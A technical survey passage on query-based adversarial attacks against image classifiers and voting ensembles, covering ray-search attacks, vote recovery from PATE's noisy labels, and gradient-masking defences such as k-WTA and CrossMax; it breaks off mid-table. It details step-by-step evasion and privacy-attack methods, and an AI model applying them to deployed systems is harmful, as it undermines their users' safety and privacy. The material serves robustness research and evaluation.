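HopSkipJump was much faster than the Boundary Attack. In tests on ResNet-50 with ImageNet photographs, where any wrong label counted, Chen and colleagues found that the median ℓ₂ change after 5,000 queries was 2.30 for HopSkipJump and 31.95 for the Boundary Attack. Targeted attacks remained difficult. HopSkipJump's median ℓ∞ change was still 0.091 after 20,000 queries, nearly twice the 0.05 limit that Ilyas and colleagues had used.

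Chen and colleagues also suggest that label-only attacks share a weakness, their dependence on queries near the boundary. A system might hinder them by limiting such queries or by answering "unknown" when its confidence is low. In principle, an attacker could treat "unknown" as a failed query and follow the edge of the wrong label's region instead, but that edge may be further from the original image.

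### Searching over rays

Cheng and colleagues took a different route and turned the problem into one about directions. From the original image x, with correct label y, they draw a ray in direction θ and ask how far along it the label changes:

g(θ) = the smallest λ > 0 for which the label at x + λ·θ/‖θ‖ is not y

In a targeted attack, the label must equal the target. The attacker looks for the direction with the smallest distance g, and the adversarial example lies at that distance along the ray.

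In the two-value example, with the original image at (0.4, 0.4), the distance to the boundary is 0.1 along (0, 1), 0.05 along (1, 0) and about 0.045 along (2, 1), which is the shortest possible. The label has only two values, but the distance shrinks gradually as the ray turns towards the best direction, so the attacker has a number to minimise. According to Cheng and colleagues, this distance, g, is usually continuous even when the classifier is not.

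To measure g for the first time, their Opt-attack steps along the ray until the label changes and then runs a binary search inside the last interval. Later measurements start from the previous distance and widen the interval by 1% at a time until it contains the boundary. The attack estimates the slope of g from differences,

(g(θ + βu) − g(θ)) / β · u

with β set to 0.005, and averages this over 20 random vectors u. It then moves θ in the direction that shortens the distance. If g is smooth enough, the attack provably reaches a direction where the slope is close to zero, but this may be a local minimum and not the shortest distance overall.

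On ResNet-50, Opt-attack reached an average ℓ₂ change of 4.71 with about 127,000 queries, while the Boundary Attack reached 5.98 with about 123,000. Cheng and colleagues also attacked gradient-boosted decision trees, which have no usable gradient. These models are themselves ensembles, since they add up the outputs of many small trees. With about 30,000 queries per input, the average ℓ₂ change was 0.55 for handwritten digits and 0.17 for a set of particle-physics measurements.

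Opt-attack uses most of its queries on binary searches, since every random vector needs one. *Sign-OPT* (Cheng, Singh and colleagues, 2019), by much of the same group, replaces each of these searches with a single query. To test whether a new direction is better, the attacker moves along it by the old direction's distance to the boundary and checks the label. If the label is wrong, the boundary is closer in the new direction; otherwise, it is further away.

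In the example, the distance along (0, 1) is 0.1. If the attacker tilts the ray to (0.2, 1) and goes the same distance, 2x₁ + x₂ is about 1.34 and the label is wrong, so the tilt helps. Tilting the other way, to (−0.2, 1), gives about 1.26 and a correct label. The attacker learns which way to turn but not by how much. Sign-OPT combines 200 such answers into one estimate, turns the ray, and only then measures the new distance with a binary search.

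On 100 ImageNet photographs, with ResNet-50 as the target and any wrong label allowed, Sign-OPT got the ℓ₂ change below 3.0 for 50% of images within 30,000 queries and 90% within 160,000. With the same query limits, the Boundary Attack reached 16.6% and 41.6%, and Opt-attack reached 14% and 34%. The Carlini–Wagner attack, which has full access to the model, reached 80%. The threshold is strict, since an ℓ₂ change of 3.0 spread evenly over the image alters each value by only about 2 steps on the scale of 0 to 255.

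Chen and Gu (2020), in *RayS*, dropped slope estimates altogether for the ℓ∞ norm. Under this norm, the best adversarial examples tend to change every value by the full amount allowed, up or down. RayS therefore considers only directions made of +1s and −1s:

1. Start with +1 everywhere, which brightens the whole image, and measure the distance to the boundary.
2. Flip the signs in one block of the image.
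3. Query the new direction at the best distance so far. If the label is correct, discard the flip, having spent one query on it.
4. If the label is wrong, keep the flip and find the new, shorter distance by binary search.
5. After trying every block, cut the blocks in half and repeat.

RayS starts with large blocks because neighbouring pixels tend to have similar gradients. On Inception-v3, with a perturbation budget of 0.05 and at most 10,000 queries per image, it caused a wrong label for 98.9% of images, with a median of 370 queries. It cannot target a particular label, but it needs only the returned label, so an attacker can use it unchanged against a majority vote.

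Chen and Gu also ran HopSkipJump under the same query limit, and it succeeded on only 19.9% of images for ResNet-50, compared with 99.8% for RayS. That is hard to reconcile with HopSkipJump's own paper, where the median ℓ∞ change on ResNet-50 was 0.017 after 5,000 queries, so more than half of those images must have been well within the 0.05 limit. The two groups used different images, but that seems unlikely to explain such a large gap. Some of RayS's lead may come from how Chen and Gu ran HopSkipJump.

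The choice of attack can badly distort a measurement of robustness. Chen and Gu tested a CIFAR-10 network trained on adversarial examples, with up to 40,000 queries per image and a budget of 0.031. Its robust accuracy was 85.1% under Sign-OPT, 76.8% under HopSkipJump and 54.0% under RayS. The best attack with full access brought it down to 50.6%, so the first two figures greatly overstated its robustness. (Sign-OPT's designers built it for the ℓ₂ norm, which puts it at a disadvantage here.)

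On another network, trained with adversarial interpolation, RayS reduced robust accuracy to 46.9%, while the attacks with full access left it at 68.9% or higher. Chen and Gu attribute this to gradient attacks following a loss function, which can be a poor guide to how close an image is to being misclassified, whereas RayS measures that distance directly.

### What it costs to do without scores

The targeted attacks by Ilyas and colleagues make labels look enormously expensive. The gap is much smaller for attacks that accept any wrong label. All four attacks below had Inception-v3 as their target and a budget of 0.05:

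| Attack | Feedback | Goal | Success | Median queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NES | all scores | one chosen label | 99.2% | 11,550 |
| NES with substitute score | one label | one chosen label | 90% | 2.7 million |
| Square Attack | all scores | any wrong label | 99.7% | 24 |
| RayS | one label | any wrong label | 98.9% | 370 |

Hiding the scores multiplies the median number of queries by about 234 in the first pair and by about 15 in the second. The second factor is approximate because the results come from separate experiments. At Clarifai's 2018 price, the median RayS attack would cost about 90 cents, while the 2018 label-only attack would have cost $6,500 per image. A defender who hides the scores can't count on the higher cost, especially if any mistake by the system is enough for the attacker.

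### Surrogates and momentum

Two papers from 2025 improve the ray search itself. Ma and colleagues borrow directions from surrogate models, which the attacker can examine freely. The attacker wants the gradient of g on the surrogate, but binary search returns only a distance. Ma and colleagues prove that this gradient is parallel to a simpler one. To compute the simpler gradient, the attacker follows the ray to the surrogate's decision boundary and differentiates the surrogate's margin there with respect to the ray's direction, which takes no queries to the target.

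A direction taken from a surrogate model may be wrong, so the Prior-OPT attack tests it on the target. It uses binary search to measure how much the distance to the target's decision boundary changes along each surrogate direction, and weights the direction accordingly. It estimates the rest of the gradient as Sign-OPT does, from one-query signs along random directions. For 3,072 input values and 200 directions, the paper's formula shows that adding a surrogate direction with a cosine of 0.3 to the true gradient raises the estimate's own typical cosine from 0.20 to 0.36. Sign-OPT would need about 615 random directions to reach the same accuracy.

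The choice of surrogate matters a lot. Ma and colleagues attacked a Swin Transformer, an image classifier with a very different design from ResNet-50. After 10,000 queries, Sign-OPT's average ℓ₂ change was 9.90. Prior-OPT with ResNet-50 as its only surrogate was barely better, at 9.62. Adding ConViT, which is closer in design to the target, lowered the average to 4.90, and using five surrogates lowered it to 2.58.

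Xu, Cheng and colleagues (2025), in *Improving the Convergence Rate of Ray Search Optimization for Query-Efficient Hard-Label Attacks*, added momentum. Their method, ARS-OPT, tracks the trend of earlier steps, estimates the slope at a point between the current direction and that trend, and then updates both. They prove that, for a smooth, convex g, the gap to the best distance shrinks at a rate of 1/T² after T steps of an idealised version. They give a rate of (ln T)/T for Sign-OPT. Because g may not be convex for a real classifier, the experiments matter more than the proof. A second version, PARS-OPT, combines momentum with surrogates.

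These attacks were tested on a large version of CLIP with 1,000 ImageNet photographs. An attack succeeded if it produced any wrong label with an ℓ₂ change below √(0.001·d), where d is the number of values in the image. Changing every value by about 8 on the 0–255 scale would reach that limit.

| Attack | Surrogates | Success within 2,000 queries | Success within 10,000 queries |
|---|---|---|---|
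| Sign-OPT | none | 15.2% | 19.4% |
| ARS-OPT | none | 16.2% | 30.7% |
| Prior-OPT | ResNet-50 and ConViT | 50.1% | 73.4% |
| PARS-OPT | ResNet-50 and ConViT | 48.7% | 78.8% |

Surrogates helped far more than momentum did. Without them, even the better attack failed on more than two-thirds of the images.

In targeted attacks, a method that uses surrogate models can fall behind one that doesn't. On the Inception-v4 network, Prior-OPT with two surrogates was ahead of Sign-OPT after 10,000 queries but slightly behind after 20,000, when its average ℓ₂ change was 17.98 and Sign-OPT's was 16.28. The best result came from a version of ARS-OPT that used no surrogate and drew its random vectors from a coarse 56 × 56 grid. Its average change was 15.37 after 10,000 queries and 7.38 after 20,000.

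The success threshold for images of this size is 16.4, so the average targeted attack was already below it after 10,000 queries. Ilyas and colleagues used a different network and limited the change to each value separately, so the comparison with their results is only rough, but it suggests that a targeted attack with only labels now needs about as many queries as one with scores did in 2018.

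## What do vote counts and label changes reveal about a voting ensemble?

A voting ensemble can return the winning label with its vote share, such as "stop, 2 votes of 3", or the label alone. An attacker can use the vote share as the score in a score-based attack, but is limited to decision-based attacks if the ensemble returns only the label.

When n members vote between two classes, the wrong class can receive anywhere from 0 to n votes. The vote count therefore has n + 1 possible values and gives the attacker at most log₂(n + 1) bits of information per query, where one bit is the information gained from a question with two equally likely answers. The limit is 2 bits for three members and about 5.7 for fifty. A label gives at most 1 bit, however many members vote. The gap widens with more classes. For 250 members and ten classes, the full vote counts could give up to 53 bits and the label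 up to 3.3. A query reaches these limits only if every possible answer is equally likely. Close to an image that all the members recognise, nearly every query returns the same unanimous vote, so the attacker learns very little from either vote counts or labels.

### Three members along one ray

Suppose three members correctly label a picture "stop". The attacker moves away from the picture in a straight line, and the members switch to "speed limit" at distances of 1.0, 1.6 and 2.4.

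| Distance | Members that have switched | Vote share for "stop" | Label |
|---|---|---|---|
| below 1.0 | none | 3 of 3 | stop |
| 1.0 to 1.6 | Member 1 | 2 of 3 | stop |
| 1.6 to 2.4 | Members 1 and 2 | 1 of 3 | speed limit |
| above 2.4 | all | 0 of 3 | speed limit |

No member's label changes between these distances. *Robust Attacks against Multiple Classifiers* (Perdomo and Singer, 2019) proves more generally that n classifiers with k labels divide the input space into kⁿ regions, within each of which every classifier's label is constant. Three members and two labels give eight regions, and the ray passes through four of them.

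The ensemble's label changes at 1.6, the median of the three distances. With an odd number of members, the wrong label wins as soon as (n + 1)/2 of them have switched, and that happens at the middle distance when the distances are in order. If gᵢ(θ) is member i's own distance to its boundary in direction θ, the ensemble's ray distance is therefore

g(θ) = median of g₁(θ), …, gₙ(θ)

The member at the median is the pivotal member, because its switch changes the ensemble's label. Here that is Member 2.

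A binary search finds Member 2's boundary without any knowledge of Member 2. Suppose the attacker knows that the label is right at distance 0 and wrong at 4. The search then goes as follows:

| Query | Distance | Label | Interval that remains |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | speed limit | 0 to 2 |
| 2 | 1 | stop | 1 to 2 |
| 3 | 1.5 | stop | 1.5 to 2 |
| 4 | 1.75 | speed limit | 1.5 to 1.75 |
| 5 | 1.625 | speed limit | 1.5 to 1.625 |
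| 6 | 1.5625 | stop | 1.5625 to 1.625 |
| 7 | 1.5938 | stop | 1.5938 to 1.625 |
| 8 | 1.6094 | speed limit | 1.5938 to 1.6094 |
| 9 | 1.6016 | speed limit | 1.5938 to 1.6016 |

Locating the boundary to within 0.01 takes nine queries, since 4/2⁸ is 0.016 and 4/2⁹ is 0.008. A single network with its boundary at 1.6 would return the same nine labels.

Publishing the vote share would not shorten this search, because each query still shows only whether Member 2 has switched, but it would let the attacker find the other two distances as well. Finding all three to the same precision takes 24 queries, slightly fewer than three separate searches would take, because the first two queries narrow the range of possible distances for more than one member.

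Image processing uses the same procedure. A rank filter replaces each pixel with a ranked value from its neighbours, such as the median. It can be computed by picking a brightness threshold, counting how many neighbours reach it, and searching for the highest threshold that enough of them reach. Marcondes, Alves and Hashimoto (2026), in *Neural Disjunctive Normal Forms for Learning Exact Rank Filters*, point out that bisection needs about log₂(m + 1) of these vote counts, where m is the highest brightness level. They also describe a drawback for training. The filter's output responds only to the neighbour that holds the chosen rank, so the derivative with respect to every other neighbour is zero.

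The ensemble's boundary depends on the pivotal member in the same way. If the defender strengthens Member 1 so that it switches at 1.5 instead of 1.0, the ensemble's boundary stays at 1.6. Strengthening Member 2 so that it switches at 1.7 moves the boundary to 1.7.

Real models' boundaries may lie closer together than in this example. *The Space of Transferable Adversarial Examples* (Tramèr, Papernot and colleagues, 2017) measured them for handwritten digits. In the direction of an adversarial example, one neural network changed its label at an average distance of 1.64, and a second network's boundary was 0.32 away from the first one's. The gap grew to 0.63 when the second network had trained on adversarial examples. With gaps that small, the vote stays unanimous for most of the way to the ensemble's boundary, and then the original label loses its votes over a short distance. A published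 vote share therefore gives the attacker little warning that the boundary is near.

### Smoothing the votes

A small step from the original picture changes neither the vote share nor the label, so both have a slope of zero there. The attacker can get a nonzero slope by adding random noise and averaging the answers, as the score-based attacks do. Suppose the noise shifts the position along the ray and is normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1.

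A member with its boundary at distance d switches whenever the noise exceeds d, which happens with probability 1 − Φ(d), where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. If the attacker first moves forward by a small amount t, the probability becomes 1 − Φ(d − t). Its slope at t = 0 is φ(d), the height of the normal curve at d.

| | Distance d | Probability of a switch, 1 − Φ(d) | Slope, φ(d) |
|---|---|---|---|
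| Member 1 | 1.0 | 0.159 | 0.242 |
| Member 2 | 1.6 | 0.055 | 0.111 |
| Member 3 | 2.4 | 0.008 | 0.022 |
| Average | | 0.074 | 0.125 |

The expected share of switched votes is the average over the members: (0.159 + 0.055 + 0.008)/3 = 0.074, with a slope of (0.242 + 0.111 + 0.022)/3 = 0.125. For the label, only Member 2's row matters. All three members see the same noisy picture, so the majority switches exactly when the noise exceeds 1.6. The probability is 0.055 and the slope is 0.111. (If each member received its own independent noise, the majority would switch with a probability of only about 0.010.)

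Hiding the votes therefore reduces the slope by only about a ninth. It also makes each answer less precise, because a label shows no partial progress. An attacker who estimates the slope by multiplying each answer by its noise and averaging needs about 900 queries with vote shares, or about 1,800 with labels, to reduce the standard error to a tenth of the slope.

The vote share is much more useful when the noise is narrower. With a standard deviation of 0.5, one noisy query in 44 changes at least one vote, but only about one in 1,460 changes the label. In theory, wider noise solves this by changing the label more often, but in practice a very noisy picture may get a label that has little to do with the nearest boundary.

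### What hiding the margin costs the attacker

An attacker who sees only labels can work at the boundary instead of smoothing from the original picture. There, the hidden votes would add almost no information. Suppose the attacker is at 1.6 and adds noise with a standard deviation of 0.1. Member 1's boundary is six standard deviations behind and Member 3's is eight ahead, so in practice only Member 2's vote changes. A published vote share would therefore switch between 2 of 3 and 1 of 3 exactly when the label switches between "stop" and "speed limit".

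The attacker uses the extra queries to find the boundary. In this example, that takes up to nine queries for a new ray, and fewer when the attacker already knows roughly where the boundary is.

Label-only output hinders random search more, because the label doesn't change until the attack has succeeded. With three members, the vote share can fall only one step, from 3 of 3 to 2 of 3, before the label changes. With 51 members it can fall 25 steps, so random search gets much finer feedback from a large ensemble that returns its votes than from a small one. If the ensemble returns only labels, the extra members give the attacker no additional feedback.

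A vote share can also help an attacker choose which picture to attack. Zheng, Yan and colleagues (2023) compared 29 query-based attacks in *BlackboxBench* and found that inputs far from the decision boundary took more queries under every type of query attack. A picture that starts with a 2-to-1 vote needs only one more vote to switch. It may still be far from the boundary, but it is a better choice than a picture with a unanimous vote.

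Hiding the votes of a three-member ensemble probably hinders an attacker less than hiding a single network's continuous scores, because the vote count for a class has only four possible values and so gives the attacker little guidance even when visible.

### From one pivotal member to the next

To find a smaller perturbation, the attacker turns the ray and measures the distance again. Suppose a turn of size s shortens Member 2's distance to 1.6 − s, lengthens Member 1's to 1.0 + 0.5s, and leaves Member 3's at 2.4. At first the ensemble's distance equals Member 2's, so it shrinks as the ray turns. At s = 0.4, Members 1 and 2 both switch at 1.2. At s = 0.6, Member 2 switches at 1.0 and Member 1 at 1.3, so Member 1 is now pivotal and the ensemble's distance has risen from 1.2 to 1.3.

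The attacker sees only that the turn has stopped helping. Where the two boundaries meet, the label is wrong only if both members have switched, so the region of wrong labels is a corner. HopSkipJump's method of averaging short random steps still works there. If the boundaries meet at right angles, about a quarter of the steps land inside the corner instead of half, and by symmetry the average of those steps points into the middle of it. Moving in that direction goes further past both members' boundaries at once, although the attacker doesn't know that there are two members.

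An attacker with full access can choose which member to attack. One attack by Devvrit and colleagues finds the members that still vote correctly, picks the one that gives the correct label the lowest probability, takes a small step against it, and repeats. A query attacker cannot see those probabilities. But the label changes only when a pivotal member changes its vote, so an attacker who follows label changes is working against a member whose vote matters. Both attackers can ignore Member 3, since two wrong votes out of three are enough.

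Each change of pivotal member puts a kink in g(θ), which weakens the theoretical guarantees. Cheng and colleagues prove that if g is smooth, the number of steps their attack needs grows no faster than d/δ², where d is the number of input values and δ is the slope below which g counts as flat. If g has kinks but limited steepness, their bound is d²/δ³. This second bound applies to an ensemble's median distance if every member's distance is continuous and limited in steepness.

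Following the pivotal member is also a local search. It might settle on a point that fools Members 1 and 2 when a point that fools Members 1 and 3 lies closer. Three members form only three pairs, but 21 members form 352,716 sets of eleven. Perdomo and Singer prove that when the number of linear classifiers can grow, deciding whether any perturbation within the budget causes a given loss is NP-complete, even with full access to all of them. This is a worst-case result. They also prove that if some perturbation within the budget fools every linear classifier in the set, a standard gradient method gets arbitrarily close to the best perturbation. Such a perturbation often existed in their experiments.

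### When the median picture fails

The median formula assumes that an odd number of members cast equal votes under a majority rule, and that each member switches once, to the same label as the others.

A member may switch labels and then switch back. Suppose Member 2 returns to "stop" at distance 1.9. The ensemble is then wrong between 1.6 and 1.9, right between 1.9 and 2.4, and wrong again beyond that. The binary search starts at distance 2, gets the answer "stop", discards everything closer and ends up at 2.4. This is a real boundary, but it is 50% further away than the nearest one. The scan that Cheng and colleagues use for their first measurement avoids this if its steps are short enough. With steps of 0.25, it reaches a wrong label at 1.75 on the seventh query, and five more queries locate the boundary at 1.6. Steps longer than 0.3 could skip the region between 1.6 and 1.9.

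With several classes, the result depends on which labels the members switch to. If Member 1 switches to "speed limit" and Member 2 to "yield", the labels tie at one vote each at 1.6. A system that requires more than half of the votes rejects the picture, while one that picks the label with the most votes needs a tie-break. In larger ensembles, a label can win without a majority. Suppose seven members cast 4 votes for "stop", 2 for "speed limit" and 1 for "yield". If two "stop" voters switch to "yield", then "yield" wins with three of the seven votes.

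An attacker can tell from published vote counts how many members must switch their votes for each rival label to win, but not whether those switches are possible. *Exact Certification of Neural Networks and Partition Aggregation Ensembles against Label Poisoning* (2026) addresses this question for an attacker who corrupts the training labels. An analysis that treats the members as black boxes must assume that a single corrupted label can change a member's vote. Knowing how the members work can rule out some of those switches, which gives a stronger guarantee for the same vote.

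Ties matter whenever the number of members is even. Adding a fourth member that switches at 3.0 makes the vote 2 to 2 between 1.6 and 2.4. The ensemble's boundary is then at 2.4 if ties go to "stop" and at 1.6 if they go to "speed limit". Devvrit and colleagues broke ties in their experiments by returning a randomly chosen member's prediction. Under that rule, each query between 1.6 and 2.4 is equally likely to return either label, so a binary search can end anywhere in that range. An attacker who repeats the same query there will get both labels, which reveals the tie.

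Weighted votes replace the median with a weighted median. *Multivariate Medians for Image and Shape Analysis* (2019) defines this as the half-way quantile, which is the value where the weights, added in order of their values, reach a total of one half. If the three members have weights of 0.2, 0.2 and 0.6, the ensemble switches at 2.4, and Member 3 is pivotal. With weights of 0.6, 0.2 and 0.2, it switches at 1.0. The binary search finds the right distance in either case without using the weights.

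A unanimity rule produces two boundaries, one at the smallest of the members' distances and one at the largest. The system answers "stop" up to 1.0, refuses to answer between 1.0 and 2.4, and answers "speed limit" after that. *Hot PATE* (2023) describes a more general rule, in which the system returns a label only if it has at least T votes. With 250 members, two classes and T set to 150, refusals begin when the 101st member switches and end when the 150th does. A defender might adopt such a rule to avoid answering in close votes, but it lets the attacker locate two points in the order of the members' distances instead of the single point available under a plain majority vote.

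### Recovering the votes from noisy labels

*Hot PATE* takes its name from Private Aggregation of Teacher Ensembles, or PATE, a method for protecting training data. PATE divides the data into separate parts and trains one model, called a teacher, on each part. For each query, the teachers vote, and the system adds random noise to each class's vote count and returns only the label with the highest noisy count. The noise provides differential privacy, a mathematical limit on how much any single training record can affect the answers.

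This noise also reveals the votes. Without it, the ensemble would return the same label every time an attacker sent the same picture. Suppose the three-member ensemble adds noise with a standard deviation of 1 to each count. The difference between two noisy counts then has a standard deviation of √2. The ensemble returns the wrong label with probability 1 − Φ(3/√2), or 1.7%, when the vote is 3 to 0, and 1 − Φ(1/√2), or 24%, when it is 2 to 1. An attacker who sends the same picture twenty times should therefore see the wrong label about five times if the vote is 2 to 1 and rarely more than once if it is 3 to 0.

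Wang, Schuster and colleagues (2022), in *In Differential Privacy, There is Truth*, turned this into an attack that recovers the vote count for every class:

1. Send the same input many times and record how often each label comes back.
2. Write down the formula for how often each label should come back, given a set of vote counts and the noise level, which PATE makes public.
3. Adjust the vote counts by gradient descent until the predicted frequencies match the recorded ones.
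4. Add the same constant to every count so that they sum to the number of teachers. This step is necessary because the frequencies depend only on the differences between counts.

The attack was tested on published vote counts from 250 teachers, for handwritten digits and for photographs of house numbers. PATE keeps a running total of the privacy lost through its answers and stops responding when the total reaches a limit. Within the usual limits, the attack misassigned an average of 11% of votes for the digits and 5% for the house numbers. With 10,000 queries per input, the error was often as low as 3%.

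Adding more noise generally made the attack more accurate. With little noise, the leading label wins almost every time, so the attacker rarely sees the others. As the standard deviation of the noise grew from 40 votes to 100, the rarer labels appeared more often and the error tended to fall. But enough noise makes every label equally likely, and in one test the error had begun to rise again at 400 votes.

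The votes can reveal facts about the person an input describes. Wang and colleagues trained 250 models to predict whether someone earned more than $50,000, using records with no information about education. They then guessed that a person had a PhD whenever fewer than 75% of the models agreed. In a test set with equal numbers of people with and without PhDs, these guesses had a precision of 75%. They attribute the disagreement to the small share of PhD holders in the data, about 1%, which leads each model to learn different accidental patterns about them.

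PATE could block the attack by storing its answer to each input and returning that answer whenever the input is repeated. But an attacker could change the input just enough that the system treats it as new, without affecting the votes. Storing answers is also impossible where the system has to keep queries confidential. The survey *Differential Privacy in Machine Learning* (2025) lists vote inference among PATE's known vulnerabilities and calls for stronger noise mechanisms, although more noise mostly helped the attacker in the experiments on this attack.

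*On the Fairness Impacts of Private Ensembles Models* (2023) proposes that private ensembles release their noisy vote counts instead of the winning label, and derives the same privacy guarantee for both. The guarantees can match because the standard analysis already assumes that the system releases every noisy count, as Chadha, Jagielski and colleagues explain in *Auditing Private Prediction* (2024). The guarantee covers only the training data, so it does not limit what the counts reveal about the input or how much they help an attacker find an adversarial example.

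Chadha and colleagues measured how much PATE and three similar systems reveal about their training records, and found much less leakage when the attacker could not choose the queries. Wang's group tried to learn the votes on a particular input. In both cases the attacker wants private information, and the ensemble's answers can all be correct. An evasion attacker instead changes an input they already know, and succeeds when the ensemble labels it incorrectly.

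An attacker could still use recovered votes as a score for evasion, but reconstructing them accurately at every step would take a very large number of queries. If each query were repeated 10,000 times, the median score-based attack by Ilyas and colleagues would take more than 100 million queries. A much rougher estimate is enough for evasion, since the attacker only has to know whether a change has brought the vote closer to switching.

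## Does a voting rule with no gradient stop an attack?

Attackers with full access to a network usually look for adversarial examples by following its gradient. A majority vote gives them no gradient to follow, so their attack can fail even when adversarial examples exist within the perturbation budget. Researchers call this gradient masking, which Zhang, Schlarmann and colleagues (2024) define in *Evaluating the Robustness of the "Ensemble Everything Everywhere" Defense* as a gradient that does not usefully point towards the nearest adversarial examples. An attacker who searches another way could still find those examples.

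### What a vote does to the gradient

A vote count stays constant between its jumps, so its derivative there is zero. In the example where three members switch at distances of 1.0, 1.6 and 2.4, the count for "stop" drops by one at each of those points. The slope measured across a gap of width h around a jump is −1/h, which steepens without limit as h shrinks, so no derivative exists at the jump. The jumps lie on surfaces with no volume, so the count's gradient at an input picked at random will almost certainly be zero.

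The members still have gradients of their own. By the chain rule, the ensemble's gradient is

∇F(x) = Σ (∂A/∂fᵢ) · ∇fᵢ(x)

where ∂A/∂fᵢ measures how the combined answer responds to member i. A vote makes that factor zero almost everywhere, which wipes out every member's gradient.

An attacker with full access can replace the missing gradient with an approximation. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner introduced a method for this, backward pass differentiable approximation (BPDA), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018). The attacker runs the input through the real system, but computes the gradient as if the component without a useful gradient were a smooth function that behaves similarly. For a majority vote, the mean of the members' probabilities is an obvious substitute. For a component that cleans up the image before classification, computing the gradient as if the component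 did nothing often works. They examined nine defences, seven of which relied on masked gradients, and broke six of those seven completely and one partially.

BPDA needs the members' internals, so an attacker limited to queries can't use it. But that attacker never had access to a gradient, and can instead measure how the ensemble's answers change when the input moves some distance.

### Rounded scores

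In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) describe a thought experiment in which an undefended network's logits are rounded extremely finely. The rounded logits form a staircase, so every gradient is zero or undefined and backpropagation fails, but an attacker can still estimate the slope of the original logits from differences between the returned scores.

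To estimate the slope of a rounded score, an attacker needs a step large enough to change the score by much more than the rounding increment. Suppose a score rises by 2 for each unit of change in the input, and the system rounds it to the nearest 0.001. Between points 0.05 above and 0.05 below the current input, the unrounded score differs by 0.2. Rounding can shift that difference by at most 0.001, so the estimated slope lies between 1.99 and 2.01. With a step of 0.0001, the unrounded scores would differ by only 0.0004, which is less than one rounding increment. The estimate would then be either 0 or 5, which is right on average but useless as a single measurement.

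An attacker with full access could delete the rounding. Tramèr and colleagues found a similar, accidental weakness in a published defence based on error-correcting codes. Its last operation took the logarithm of an exponential, which leaves the value unchanged but makes the computed gradients unstable.

### k-Winners-Take-All

*Enhancing Adversarial Defense by k-Winners-Take-All* (Xiao, Zhong and Zheng, 2019) proposes a defence, k-WTA, designed to destroy the gradient. After each layer, it keeps the k largest values and sets the rest to zero. k-WTA is a single network, not an ensemble, but it has the same kind of jumps as a vote.

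Suppose k is 2 and a layer produces the values 3.00, 2.01, 2.00 and 0.50. The layer passes on the first and second values. If a tiny change to the image swaps the middle two values, the layer passes on the first and third instead. A unit in the next layer that adds the second value and subtracts the third would then jump from 2.01 to −2.01. Xiao and colleagues prove that in a wider layer, a smaller change is enough to alter which values the layer passes on.

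They expected BPDA to fail as well, because they knew of no smooth function that approximates the whole network and argued that errors from approximating each layer would quickly accumulate. On CIFAR-10, with a budget of 8/255, they reported robust accuracies of 13.1% for a network with ordinary training and 50.0% for one trained on adversarial examples. Their only black-box test was a transfer attack from a separately trained copy of the network. Tramèr and colleagues consider this weak evidence, because two copies with different random starting weights can differ greatly internally, and even the best transfer attacks typically succeed less than half the time.

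Tramèr and colleagues first tried projected gradient descent (PGD), which repeatedly steps along the gradient and clips the result to the budget. They used 400 steps, while the original evaluation had used at most 40. The loss, which measures how wrong the network's answer is, swung up and down, and the attack seemed to find adversarial examples only by chance. A plot of the network's scores along a random direction showed plateaus with abrupt jumps between them, though the largest change in the plot was 0.1%. A gradient computed on a plateau doesn't reflect the jumps at its edges.

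The final attack averaged over 20,000 random perturbations at each of 100 steps, with noise as wide as the perturbation budget. Robust accuracy fell to 0% for the network with ordinary training and 0.16% for the adversarially trained one. Adversarial training usually leaves a CIFAR-10 network with robust accuracy of around 50% at this budget, so adding k-WTA had made the second network much less robust.

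### Did that attack use queries or gradients?

The answer matters here, because only a query-based result would show that an outsider could do the same, and the paper is inconsistent about it. In the text, Tramèr and colleagues propose a black-box attack that "directly queries the target model" and estimates gradients from finite differences. The formula they print averages gradients instead. Leaving out constants, the two versions are:

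- **As printed:** average of ∇L(x + δ) + ∇L(x − δ)
- **Finite differences:** average of [L(x + δ) − L(x − δ)] · δ

L is the loss and δ is the random noise. The printed version requires full access to the network, while the other version needs only scores.

Later sources disagree about how to classify the attack. In *Beware the Black-Box*, Mahmood, Gurevin and colleagues (2020) describe it as white-box and write that Tramèr's group suggested a query attack but never ran one. *Defeating Noisy Gradients*, a tutorial for the security-testing library SecML-Torch, describes its version of the attack as using only queries.

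The query reading is more likely. The printed formula divides by the width of the noise, which is necessary for a finite-difference estimate but not for an average of gradients. Tramèr and colleagues also ask whether direct gradient descent could succeed "instead of performing a black-box attack", which implies that theirs was a black-box attack. Their diagnosis was that gradients miss the jumps, and averaging gradients from many plateaus would still miss them, whereas differences between losses include them. For a majority vote, every gradient would be zero, so the average would be zero too.

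SecML-Torch's demonstration fits the same pattern, though it used only five images. A standard PGD attack left all five correctly classified, and a version that kept the best point it found left three. An attack that averaged over 300 random samples per step left one.

### Boosted trees

Boosted decision trees provide clearer evidence, because the attack used only labels and the target was a true aggregated model. A decision tree compares input values with fixed thresholds. One tree might add 0.3 to a class's score if a certain pixel is brighter than 0.5, and subtract 0.2 otherwise. The ensemble adds up many such constants, so its score changes only in jumps and its gradient is zero wherever it exists. Cheng and colleagues note that gradient attacks do not work on these models, even with full access.

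Opt-attack made rapid progress on the trees. On handwritten digits, its average ℓ₂ change was 0.61 after about 5,100 queries and 0.55 after about 30,000. On the particle-physics data, the average was 0.35 after about 4,200 queries and 0.22 after about 11,100.

In the same paper, fooling a convolutional network trained on the same digits still took an average change of 1.01 after about 126,000 queries. If both models used the same pixel scale, fooling the trees took roughly half as large a change, even though only the network has a usable gradient.

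The distance to the boundary can still jump for trees. Their boundaries consist of flat pieces perpendicular to the axes, and a ray that turns past the edge of one piece may travel much further before it reaches the next. Cheng and colleagues' guarantees assume that this doesn't happen, so the evidence that the attack works on trees comes only from the experiments.

### CrossMax

Some aggregation rules mask gradients without removing them. Fort and Lakshminarayanan (2024), in *Ensemble everything everywhere*, wanted a rule that no single overconfident member could dominate. They took the idea from Vickrey auctions, in which the highest bidder wins but pays the second-highest bid. Their rule, CrossMax, works as follows:

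1. From each member's logits, subtract that member's largest logit. Its favourite class now has 0, and the other classes have negative values.
2. For each class, subtract the largest value that any member now gives it. Every class now has a 0 from at least one member.
3. Score each class by the median of its values. If the members differ in quality, use the k-th highest value instead (the released code uses the third highest).
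4. Return the class with the highest score.

In the stop-sign example, the third member's confidence was enough to win under summed logits. CrossMax gives a different result:

| | Logit, stop | Logit, speed limit | Stop after step 1 | Speed limit after step 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Member 1 | 0.4 | 0 | 0 | −0.4 |
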